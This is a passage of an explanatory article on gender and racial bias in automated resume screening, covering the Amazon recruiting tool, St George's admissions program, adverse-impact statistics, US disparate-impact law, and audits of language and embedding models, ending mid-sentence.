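# Bias in AI resume screening and candidate ranking: the Amazon recruiting tool and later audits

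## How resume screening software ranks applicants, and what counts as bias

A resume screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters job applications before or alongside a human decision. The applicants it forwards to a person or places at the top of the ranking make up the shortlist. Employers use these tools because openings often draw more applications than recruiters have time to read. Some tools have favored one sex or race over another. The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. Since then, researchers have tested language models on invented applicants, audited commercial products and studied how recruiters respond to biased recommendations.

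### From submission to the recruiter's screen

Suppose an accountant applies through a company's careers page. The resume goes into an applicant tracking system, the database where the employer stores and searches applications. A parser converts the file into fields for employers, job titles, dates, degrees and skills. If the parser misreads a two-column layout and drops a job, every later step proceeds as if the accountant never held it.

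The tool then compares the fields, or the whole text, with the job description and produces a score. It sorts the applicants by score and applies a cutoff, which may be a minimum score or a fixed number of places. The recruiter opens a list that starts with the best match. With 1,000 applicants and a shortlist of 100, the person in 101st place may have scored only slightly lower than the person in 100th, but the recruiter may never open that file, so an application can fail without anyone rejecting it.

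*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs instead of sifting incoming applications, but the steps are much the same. A model scores CVs against the job posting and shows the recruiter the top matches. The recruiter can assess or skip that list before searching by hand. Across 58,765 jobs, recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs and contacted about 23 people per job. Recruiters see only a small fraction of the database for each job, so the order of the list matters a great deal.

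### Four kinds of tool

The oldest and simplest tools apply keyword rules. An employer requires a certain license, five years of experience or the word "audit", and the software keeps the resumes that match. Jobindex's manual search works this way, with free-text keywords and filters such as education, language skills and salary expectations. Rules are easier to check than a statistical model because anyone can read them and see what they do. They can still disadvantage one group more than another. For example, a filter against employment gaps would remove more women than men wherever more women take time off to raise children.

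A second approach is to train a model on past hiring decisions. The developer gives it old resumes labeled by outcome, and the model learns which features were associated with success. Because no one writes the rules, a bad one can go unnoticed. If past managers preferred men, features common on men's resumes get positive weights, and the model repeats the preference. The result depends heavily on the label. Jobindex does not know which candidates its clients hire, so it trained its model on whether candidates responded well to being contacted about a job. Such a model learns who welcomes contact rather than who gets hired, but it could still pick up a gender pattern if men and women respond differently to the same kinds of job.

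A screening tool that uses an embedding model needs no hiring history. The model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tool computes one vector for the job description and one for each resume, then compares them, usually by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated such a tool by keeping the 10% of resumes most similar to each job description. Bias can enter because the vector reflects the whole resume, including the applicant's name, and because the model learned its associations from large amounts of general text.

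An employer using a prompted chat model gives a general-purpose language model the job description, one or more resumes and plain-language instructions, such as to score an applicant from 1 to 10 or choose the better of two. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) treated the chat model as a function that takes two resumes and either picks one or abstains. They noted that many real systems do not allow abstention because the employer wants to rank applicants and take the top few. When the model must choose between two equally good applicants, its choice may depend on their names. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use chat models without modifying them, and they cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do so without their employer's approval.

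### How many employers use them

The most informative recent figures come from a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, their professional association. It found that 39% of organizations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among extra-large organizations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. The 27% includes employers that use AI only to schedule interviews or place job ads, so the share that uses it to screen resumes must be lower. But some respondents probably don't count keyword filters as AI. And because big employers receive so many applications, the share of applications screened by software could well exceed the share of employers that use it.

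Companies that run resume-building services report much higher numbers. A 2026 Resume Genius report, covered in Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, found that 79% of 1,000 hiring managers polled said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% reported using it to screen or rank applications. Resume.org surveyed 1,399 US workers in August 2025 and found that 57% of their companies used AI in hiring, according to HR Tech Feed's *Survey*. Of those companies, 79% used it to review resumes, or about 45% of all the companies. MyPerfectResume polled 1,000 HR employees in March 2026 for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, which reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), from the accountants' institute WICPA, repeats that figure and also reports that 65% of hiring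 managers said AI rejects applicants before any human reviews them.

These companies have a commercial interest in job seekers worrying about software, and "AI somewhere in hiring" is a loose category. The answers that concern resumes directly, 35% and about 45%, are much closer to SHRM's figure than the headline numbers are. Numbers near 100% deserve more suspicion. Wilson and Caliskan repeat an estimate that 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring, Kaya and Bogers give 99%, and Castleman and colleagues mention "roughly 90% of employers" but qualify it with "allegedly". All three papers took their numbers from other publications. Castleman and colleagues found no reliable statistics on how many employers use chat models out of the box, which they attributed to business secrecy.

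### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest way to look for bias is to compare groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their automated tools.

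The usual US test for whether an impact ratio is too low is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted with three other federal agencies. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one. They included several exceptions, the most important of which concerns sample size.

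Take a tool that screens 600 men and 400 women and advances 120 of the men (20%) and 56 of the women (14%). The impact ratio is 14/20, or 0.70. To see whether chance could explain the gap, one can compute

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the overall rate, here 176/1,000 or 17.6%. The gap of 6 percentage points divided by a standard error of about 2.5 points gives z of about 2.4. By convention a z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one less than 5% of the time.

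In a smaller pool of 60 men and 40 women, of whom 12 and 6 advance, the ratio is 0.75, still below the rule's threshold, but z is only about 0.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, and two more women on the shortlist would close it. In a very large pool, a ratio that passes the rule can still reflect a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

| Applicants (men / women) | Advanced (men / women) | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
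|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 400 | 120 / 56 | 20% / 14% | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| 60 / 40 | 12 / 6 | 20% / 15% | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 6,000 / 4,000 | 1,200 / 680 | 20% / 17% | 0.85 | 3.8 |

Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.8 can still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". An unusual applicant pool can also distort the ratio. An employer that recruits women energetically may attract many who are a poor fit for the job, which would lower women's selection rate even if the tool is unbiased.

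Whether a tool breaks the four-fifths rule also depends on the cutoff. Suppose men's and women's scores would follow the same bell curve, but the tool lowers every woman's score by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the cutoff admits the top 10% of men, it admits about 6.9% of women, and the ratio of 0.69 breaks the rule. With the same penalty, a cutoff that admits the top half of men admits about 42% of women, and the ratio of 0.84 satisfies the rule.

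Under the guidelines, the agencies also look first at the whole selection process, from application to hire. If that shows no adverse impact, they usually don't scrutinize the individual steps. A screening tool with a ratio of 0.70 may therefore escape scrutiny if interviewers later favor women enough to offset it, although this doesn't help the women who never reached an interview. Outside the United States, the number 0.8 has no special status, and Kaya and Bogers use it in their Danish study only for illustration.

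### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a group without adequate justification. Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

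Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) lists the three steps of a claim in its history of the doctrine. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. A low impact ratio can therefore start a case, but the employer can answer it with a validation study, meaning evidence that the tool measures something the job requires. Under the 1978 guidelines, evidence good enough to justify a pass/fail screen may not be good enough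 to justify ranking people by score, as ranking software does.

In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will adjust decisions by race to avoid them, which is itself discrimination. The office would use disparate impact only to uncover likely intentional discrimination, and would presume that selection procedures are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defended the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the law rightly judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

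Intent is the central issue for screening tools because a model may learn from old data to mark down women without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it. The doctrine from *Griggs* covers that case fairly naturally, but the case would be much harder to challenge under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, since there may be no intent to find.

The statute itself has not changed. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC projects final action to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims after that. Employers would still be legally required to prove that a tool is job-related, but would no longer have an official method for doing so.

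### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment of equals

A gap in selection rates and unequal treatment of equal applicants are different findings, and a tool can show either one without the other.

Suppose the tool in the earlier example advances only applicants who hold a certain professional certificate, and that 120 of the 600 men and 56 of the 400 women hold it. The impact ratio is 0.70, yet the tool treats a man and a woman with the same resume exactly alike, and changing every name in the pool would not change the shortlist. Whether the tool is objectionable depends on whether the job actually requires the certificate.

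Now suppose instead that the women in the pool are stronger than the men. On merit, 120 of the 600 men (20%) and 100 of the 400 women (25%) would clear the cutoff, but the tool deducts a few points from any resume with a woman's name on it, and 20 of those women fall below the cutoff. The remaining 80 are 20% of the women, so the impact ratio is 1.0 even though 20 women lost their place because of their sex. Selection rates alone would not reveal this, but a name-swap experiment would, because it submits otherwise identical resumes under names associated with different groups and compares the outcomes.

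Kaya and Bogers address part of this problem by comparing selection rates only among qualified candidates, a measure called conditional demographic parity. In the certificate example, the ratio between the groups' rates is 1.0, provided the certificate is a fair test of qualification. In the second example it is 0.8, because 80 of 100 qualified women advance, compared with all 120 qualified men. But someone has to decide who counts as qualified, and if that judgment favors one group, the measure will hide the bias.

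Castleman and colleagues avoid relying on such judgments about real people by constructing their own resumes. They start with a resume that meets a job's required qualifications, then remove some of those or add preferred ones, so that one applicant in a pair is better by design. For equal pairs, they reword the resume and attach different demographic signals. A sound tool should pick the better applicant in an unequal pair and abstain on an equal one. If it must choose between equal applicants, it should pick each group about half the time. The unequal pairs matter because a tool that chose at random would also pick each group equally often, but would be useless for hiring.

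### Proxies

A tool can still detect an applicant's sex through proxies after names and sex are removed from the file. A proxy is a resume feature that reveals a protected trait without stating it. Wilson and Caliskan's examples include locations, word choice, and attendance at a women's college, which counted against applicants in Amazon's tool. A model with no field for sex can still learn that a phrase appears mostly on the resumes of people whom past managers turned down. If nearly all of those people were women, the phrase acts as a proxy for sex.

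Jobindex masks names, photos, birth dates and gender when its recruiters search the database, but leaves work history, education and skills visible because recruiters need them. These visible fields contain proxies for the masked information. Captaining a women's rugby team, for example, is evidence of both leadership and sex, and no edit can hide the applicant's sex and keep the evidence of leadership without rewriting the applicant's record. Wilson and Caliskan concluded that removing all such information is infeasible and sometimes inadvisable, since much of it is inseparable from achievements relevant to the job.

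## The Amazon recruiting tool, and why deleting gendered words did not fix it

Amazon's engineers noticed that their tool penalized resumes containing the word "women's" and edited it to treat the word as neutral, but the project failed anyway. Almost everything publicly known about the tool comes from one Reuters article, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

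### What Reuters reported

Amazon began the work in 2014, shortly before its global headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and late 2018, to 575,700. At its engineering hub in Edinburgh, it set up a team that grew to about a dozen people to build software that could crawl the web and spot candidates worth recruiting. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One of Dastin's sources said managers wanted to feed in 100 resumes, get back the top five and hire those people.

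The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. The training data were resumes sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realized that the tool was not gender-neutral in rating candidates for software and other technical jobs. It penalized resumes that included "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants have, such as writing code in common programming languages, and favored verbs more common on male engineers' resumes. The two published examples, "executed" and "captured", come from a single source.

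Amazon edited the models to treat the particular terms it had found as neutral, but the sources told Dastin that the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. They also said the models frequently recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random, a fault that retellings of the story often omit. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Bias alone may not have ended the project, since Amazon would have had a reason to keep repairing a tool that was good at finding programmers.

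Accounts differ on whether the tool affected anyone's application. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on the rankings. Amazon did not elaborate, and it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if Amazon meant that no recruiter used its star ratings as a formal assessment. Even then, recruiters might never have evaluated someone the tool ranked low. No one has publicly identified a woman who lost a job or an interview because of the tool.

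Amazon never published the code, the training data or any error rates. Outsiders therefore don't know how many stars an applicant lost for having the word "women's" on a resume, how many of the 500 models penalized it, or what shares of men and of women the tool would have shortlisted. Without this information, they can't measure the size of the bias or compute an impact ratio. The case is still good evidence that a capable company can build a biased screening tool without meaning to.

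### How a model learns to penalize a word

A model that learns from examples needs groups to compare, such as hired and rejected applicants, and a word gets a weight only if it is more common in one group than in the other. The usual explanation for the bias, that Amazon trained its models mostly on men's resumes, is therefore incomplete.

One of the simplest models of this kind, called naive Bayes, gives each term the weight

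w = ln(share of successful resumes with the term / share of comparison resumes with the term)

and scores an applicant by adding up the weights of the terms on the resume. A term with a weight of zero makes no difference. Two invented examples show how "women's" can end up with a negative weight.

Suppose first that the model compares hired applicants with rejected ones, and that 900 men and 100 women applied. Managers hired 99 of the men (11%) and 7 of the women (7%). The word "women's" appears on the resumes of 30 women, 2 of whom were hired. It is therefore on 2 of the 106 hired resumes (1.9%) and 28 of the 894 rejected ones (3.1%). This gives the word a weight of about −0.5, so adding it to a resume multiplies the applicant's estimated odds of being a good hire by about 0.6.

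If the managers had instead hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women, including 3 of the 30 women with the word on their resumes, the word would appear on 3 of 100 hired resumes and 27 of 900 rejected ones. That is 3% of each, so the weight would be zero, even though the training data are still 90% male. In this design, the penalty comes from managers hiring women at a lower rate than men, not from the shortage of women in the data.

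Now suppose the developer has no record of rejections. The model compares the resumes of the company's current engineers with a general pool of resumes, half of them from women. If 30% of women and no men use the word "women's", and 10% of the engineers are women, the word appears on 3% of the engineers' resumes and 15% of those in the pool. The weight is about −1.6, which divides the estimated odds by five. The weight would be the same even if the company had hired fairly from applicants who were 90% male, because the model has learned how the engineers differ from the general pool, and one difference is that most of the engineers are men.

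| Invented comparison | Successful resumes with "women's" | Comparison resumes with "women's" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired vs. rejected, women hired less often | 2 of 106 (1.9%) | 28 of 894 (3.1%) | −0.5 |
| Hired vs. rejected, equal hiring rates | 3 of 100 (3%) | 27 of 900 (3%) | 0 |
| Current engineers vs. general pool | 3% | 15% | −1.6 |

Dastin did not report which comparison Amazon used, and later writers have described it differently. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, wrote that the model had learned from historical hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, described the tool as favoring resumes that resembled those of existing engineers. On that reading, the women's colleges counted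 against applicants because few Amazon engineers had attended them.

The details in the Reuters article don't clearly show which groups the models compared. If the models had compared engineers with the general public, programming skills should have been among the strongest signals, yet the models gave them little weight. That low weight fits a comparison of hired with rejected IT applicants, since both groups can program. But it would fit either comparison if the software automatically discounted very common terms, as many word-counting systems do.

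The verbs are more consistent with the comparison to a general pool. Suppose 30% of men and 15% of women write "executed" on their resumes, and that managers don't care about the word. It would appear on 28.5% of the engineers' resumes and 22.5% of those in the general pool, so it would get a weight of about +0.24. In the example with hired and rejected applicants, it would get only about +0.02.

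The verbs also help explain why deleting the obvious terms may achieve so little. In the example with a general pool, "women's" lowers the scores of the 30% of women who use it by 1.6 points, which averages about 0.48 points across all women. "Executed" puts the average woman only about 0.035 points behind the average man, so little that an engineer reading a list of weights would probably pass over it. But fourteen such verbs together create as large an average gap as "women's" does, and each of Amazon's models recognized about 50,000 terms.

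Deleting the word and retraining the model may not help much either. In the hired-versus-rejected example, the 28 rejected resumes are still in the training data and still labeled as rejected. Many models, including logistic regression, estimate all their weights jointly, so removing one term shifts some of its weight to terms that tend to appear on the same resumes, such as the name of a women's college or "softball".

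Small samples make these problems worse. If managers had hired one more of the 30 applicants with "women's" on their resumes, the weight in the first example would have been about −0.07 instead of −0.5. Most of the 50,000 terms will be rare, and splitting the data among 500 models leaves even fewer examples of each. A model can then give a term a large weight because one or two people who used it happened to be hired. This may partly explain why Amazon's tool returned near-random results, though Dastin's sources blamed only unspecified problems with the data.

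### An earlier case: St George's Hospital Medical School

An admissions program at a London medical school showed the same pattern in the 1980s, and in that case Britain's Commission for Racial Equality held an official inquiry. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, summarizes the findings.

Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview. The school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies between selectors. Franglen studied how the selectors made decisions and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname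 and place of birth. The commission found that women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Collier (2020), one of the two lecturers who reported the program to the commission, described how the bias was discovered. In November 1986 Collier walked past an office where an administrator was entering applications and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. At Collier's request, the administrator entered the same application twice, changing the applicant's sex and race. Lower scores were better. As a white man, the applicant scored 19 and would have been invited to an interview. As a woman who was not white, the applicant scored 37 and would have been rejected. Because both traits changed at once,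 the 18-point gap doesn't show how much each contributed, but the administrator said race counted much more heavily than sex.

The program closely copied the panel's judgments, as in the example where a model learns from hired and rejected applicants. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that it reflected bias already in the system and introduced no new bias. The correlation of 90–95% made the program look reliable, but it measured how well the program imitated the panel, so it was also a sign that the program had copied the panel's prejudices. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. The administrator raised concerns in 1984, and a manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

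St George's also looked better than its peers, with non-European names making up about 12% of its students, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. But the share of minority students depends on who applies as well as on who gets in, and no one knew the racial makeup of the applicants.

The program had explicit inputs for race and sex. Collier could change them and see how the score changed, and the school could have fixed the program by removing them. According to Parasurama and Sedoc, Amazon's model had no input for gender. It picked up gender differences from the text of the resumes, so Amazon had no single field to delete.

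### Amazon's later screening tools

Amazon continued to pursue automated screening. In 2018 one of Dastin's sources said the company still used a "much-watered down version" of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

By 2021 Amazon had a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. ERE (2022), a recruiting trade publication, described it from a leaked internal paper that the news site Recode had obtained. The system reportedly used the resumes of high-performing current employees to select applicants who resembled them. It could send applicants for some corporate and warehouse jobs to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. According to the internal paper, the model was about as precise as manual review and was "not evidencing adverse impact".

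That description is close to the comparison that gave "women's" a weight of −1.6, except that it uses high performers instead of all engineers. Such a model can still produce equal selection rates if its developers test and correct it, or if the current workforce in a job is balanced. The claim of no adverse impact may well be true, but it comes from the company that built the tool, and Amazon has not released the numbers behind it. Equal selection rates also would not rule out unequal treatment of equally qualified people.

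Amazon has since confirmed parts of this publicly. An undated company statement says that for some types of roles, machine learning identifies candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their resumes, and that recruiters review all other resumes. This is a better safeguard than letting a tool reject people without human review, but applicants who skip the wait still have an advantage. Amazon says it studies each tool before launch and monitors results by gender and race. It also says successful candidates "tend to be more diverse" when it uses this tool, but gives no figures.

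On a more recent page, Amazon describes technology that rates during initial screening how well candidates fit a role. Amazon says that candidates who reach the interview stage with the tool's help are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round of interviews than those evaluated without it. If the comparison is sound, this tool ranks people much better than the one Amazon abandoned. The figure does not measure whether the tool ranks men and women equally well.

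Amazon now sells hiring software to other employers. In *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (April 2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a product that interviews candidates by voice and scores them. An AWS vice president told the trade site TechTarget (*Amazon Connect Talent*) that the company had based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems, and called the AI "less judgmental" than humans. Candidates will know that AI is screening them, according to CGTN (2026). Recruiters make the final decision. They see scores and transcripts without names or resumes, according to Quartz (2026).

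Hiding names from recruiters may reduce their own bias, but it can't undo any bias already in the scores. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* argues that evaluating every candidate by the same criteria helps reduce human preconceptions. It includes no results by sex or race. St George's had a similar hope for its program, which applied the same criteria to every applicant, but those criteria included race and sex.

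### How much gender remains after the names are gone

Amazon's edits were one attempt at a more general remedy, removing everything that reveals an applicant's sex. Parasurama and Sedoc tested this using a dataset of 709,000 resumes submitted to eight US IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm had called the applicant back. They trained models to predict gender from the text, then removed more and more of the clues and measured how well the models could still predict it.

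Men and women often have different jobs, so a model could infer gender partly from occupation. To limit this, Parasurama and Sedoc paired each man's resume with a woman's that had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This left 174,000 resumes from each sex. They reported AUROC, the chance that the model, given one randomly chosen resume from each sex, correctly identifies which is which. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. They also calculated the score among people who had applied to the same job.

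| Removed from the resumes | Model | AUROC | AUROC within the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, emails and web links | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Gendered words as well | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Hobbies as well | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Same as previous row | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 most predictive terms as well | BigBird | 0.78 | 0.77 |
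| 10,000 most predictive terms as well | BigBird | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 40,000 most predictive terms as well | BigBird | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The third row is the closest test of Amazon's fix. The list of gendered words included "women", "womens", "she", "sorority" and "waitress", and removing all of them lowered the score only from 0.78 to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made almost no further difference. Parasurama and Sedoc then replaced the model, which counted words, with BigBird, a language model for long documents that can also use context and writing style. On the same stripped resumes, BigBird scored 0.82, higher than the 0.78 the word-counting model had scored before the gendered words and hobbies were removed.

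The words that most helped BigBird predict gender were easy to recognize. For women, they included "Wellesley", a women's college, and "Grace" and "Hopper", presumably from the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. For men, they included "eagle" and "scout". The verbs were less obvious: "founded", "competed" and "overhauled" pointed to a man, while "volunteered", "organized" and "planned" pointed to a woman. The 20 verbs most predictive of a man did not include "executed" or "captured". That is no reason to doubt Dastin's source, because Amazon's models had different data and were learning a different task, but it suggests that no one can reliably list in advance which words to delete.

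Deleting 40,000 terms brought the score down to 0.54, but that may overstate how well deletion works. Parasurama and Sedoc removed the terms from the test resumes without retraining BigBird on the stripped text, so they measured how well a model could predict gender after losing the clues it had learned to use. A model trained on stripped resumes might find other clues. They also tried word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender stereotypes, but these scored 0.67, barely below the 0.68 for ordinary embeddings.

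### Recovering ethnic background from de-identified resumes

The same problem applies to ethnicity. Earlier research had traced most of the remaining information in anonymized resumes to the languages that applicants listed, which an employer could easily hide. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether hiding them would be enough. They wrote 20 resumes for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions of each resume listed English as the only language and differed only in a final section on community involvement, activities and interests. One version had no cultural cues, and the others had explicit, moderate or faint cues that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese.

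Chen and Xiao then prompted nine open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, to identify the applicant's background or answer that it was unclear. The models named the intended group 75.7% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% for the worst model to 69% for the best. An employer therefore can't assume that two models would be equally able to identify an applicant's background from the same resume.

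The information had almost no effect on the models' hiring recommendations. When Chen and Xiao asked for a suitability score from 0 to 100, any common difference between minority applicants and their Anglo counterparts was below 0.13 points. An apparent gap emerged when the models had to choose between two resumes, but it disappeared when they could declare a tie.

This is mildly reassuring, because a model can infer someone's background without using it in a score. However, the test had little power to detect small effects. All of the applicants met every mandatory requirement, and most of the models recommended shortlisting everyone, so those models' selection rates could not differ between groups. Chen and Xiao also used general-purpose models that had not been trained on any employer's past decisions. In the invented examples above, that kind of training turns a harmless clue into a penalty.

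### When a proxy is also a qualification

An employer could remove nearly all of the clues to gender by deleting enough text, but some of that text is useful. To measure the loss, Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants would get a callback, then tested it on the stripped resumes. They could lower the gender score to about 0.7 without hurting the predictions. Deleting more text made the predictions worse, and the screening model was useless by the time gender was nearly undetectable.

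An employer can remove a fair amount of gender information without making the model worse at predicting callbacks. At 0.7, though, a model can still tell a man's resume from a woman's in seven pairs out of ten. It is also somewhat uncertain how much performance would suffer if the employer removed more, because callbacks are human decisions. If recruiters favored men, a model that could no longer detect gender would predict their callbacks less accurately, and some of that drop would occur because the model had stopped reproducing their bias.

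A variation on the earlier example shows how deletion affects individual applicants. Managers again hired 99 of 900 men and 7 of 100 women. Suppose 20 of the women had attended a conference for women in computing, and managers hired 2 of them (10%), compared with 5 of the other 80 women (about 6%). The 10% rate is still slightly below the overall hiring rate of 10.6%, so a model that compares all hired applicants with all rejected ones gives the conference a weight of about −0.07, even though the women who attended were hired more often than those who didn't. Deleting the conference removes this penalty, but it also removes the evidence that distinguished those 20 women from the other 80.

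The developer could instead compare hired women only with rejected women, and hired men only with rejected men. The weight of the conference then becomes about +0.39, while the weight of "women's" shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.05. The lower hiring rate for women goes into a separate weight for sex, which the developer discards before scoring new applicants. This keeps the useful part of the proxy and drops most of the rest. The method won't work if managers were prejudiced against women who attended such conferences in particular, because that prejudice would also affect the comparison among women. It also requires the developer to know the sex of every past applicant.

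Parasurama and Sedoc similarly concluded that this information is needed. Because no one can fully hide gender from a screening model without ruining the model, they recommended constraints that explicitly take gender into account, and suggested also removing obvious clues. One of their examples is LinkedIn Recruiter, which ranks search results so that the list has a certain gender distribution. In the United States, an employer that adjusts its shortlist this way may face a disparate treatment claim.

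The Commission for Racial Equality encountered the same difficulty at St George's. Because the application form did not ask about race, nobody could compare the success rates of different groups, yet the school still inferred race from applicants' names and birthplaces. The commission recommended adding a question about race to the form.

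## Name-swap experiments on models that rank resumes by similarity

An outsider with no record of applicants' race or sex can run a name-swap experiment on invented applicants. Economists used this method on human employers for decades before anyone used it on language models, and their results provide a baseline.

### Tests of human employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented resumes. Most ads received two stronger and two weaker resumes, and one of each kind, chosen at random, had a distinctively Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A White name raised callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger resume also helped Black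 applicants less, raising their callback rate from 6.2% to 6.7%, compared with a rise from 8.5% to 10.8% for White applicants.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio of 0.92 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but in a sample this large the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favored men and others favored women, but these differences canceled out on average.

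These applications went through the companies' hiring websites, so software may have screened some of them. Kline and colleagues found that the racial gap varied little among the outside vendors whose systems run those websites. They concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. This finding doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the vendors' software.

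Because researchers assign the names at random, they can attribute a consistent difference in callbacks to the names. Attributing it to race is harder, since a name can also suggest an applicant's age or social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check whether names associated with less educated mothers got fewer callbacks, and found little relationship. They also surveyed people in Chicago and dropped Maurice and Jerome, names that are far more common among Black people but that many respondents didn't recognize as Black names.

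Name-swap experiments miss any bias that doesn't depend on the name. Amazon's tool penalized resumes containing the word "women's", and if it ignored names, a name-swap experiment would have found nothing wrong with it. An experiment on invented applicants also can't show how many real people lose a place, because that depends on who applies and how close they are to the cutoff.

### Three embedding models

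Researchers can give a model the same resume under every name on their list, whereas they can send an employer only a few resumes before someone gets suspicious. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, did this with 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations from chief executive to secondary school teacher. They used 120 first names, all with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White person. The main tests used 80 of the names, 20 each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The other 40 were White names used for a separate check.

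The three embedding models were E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. In April 2024 they scored highest on a standard document retrieval test among open models with at least a billion parameters. The results describe the technology of that time and come from a simulation, not a product that employers were using.

For each resume r and job description d, Wilson and Caliskan calculated

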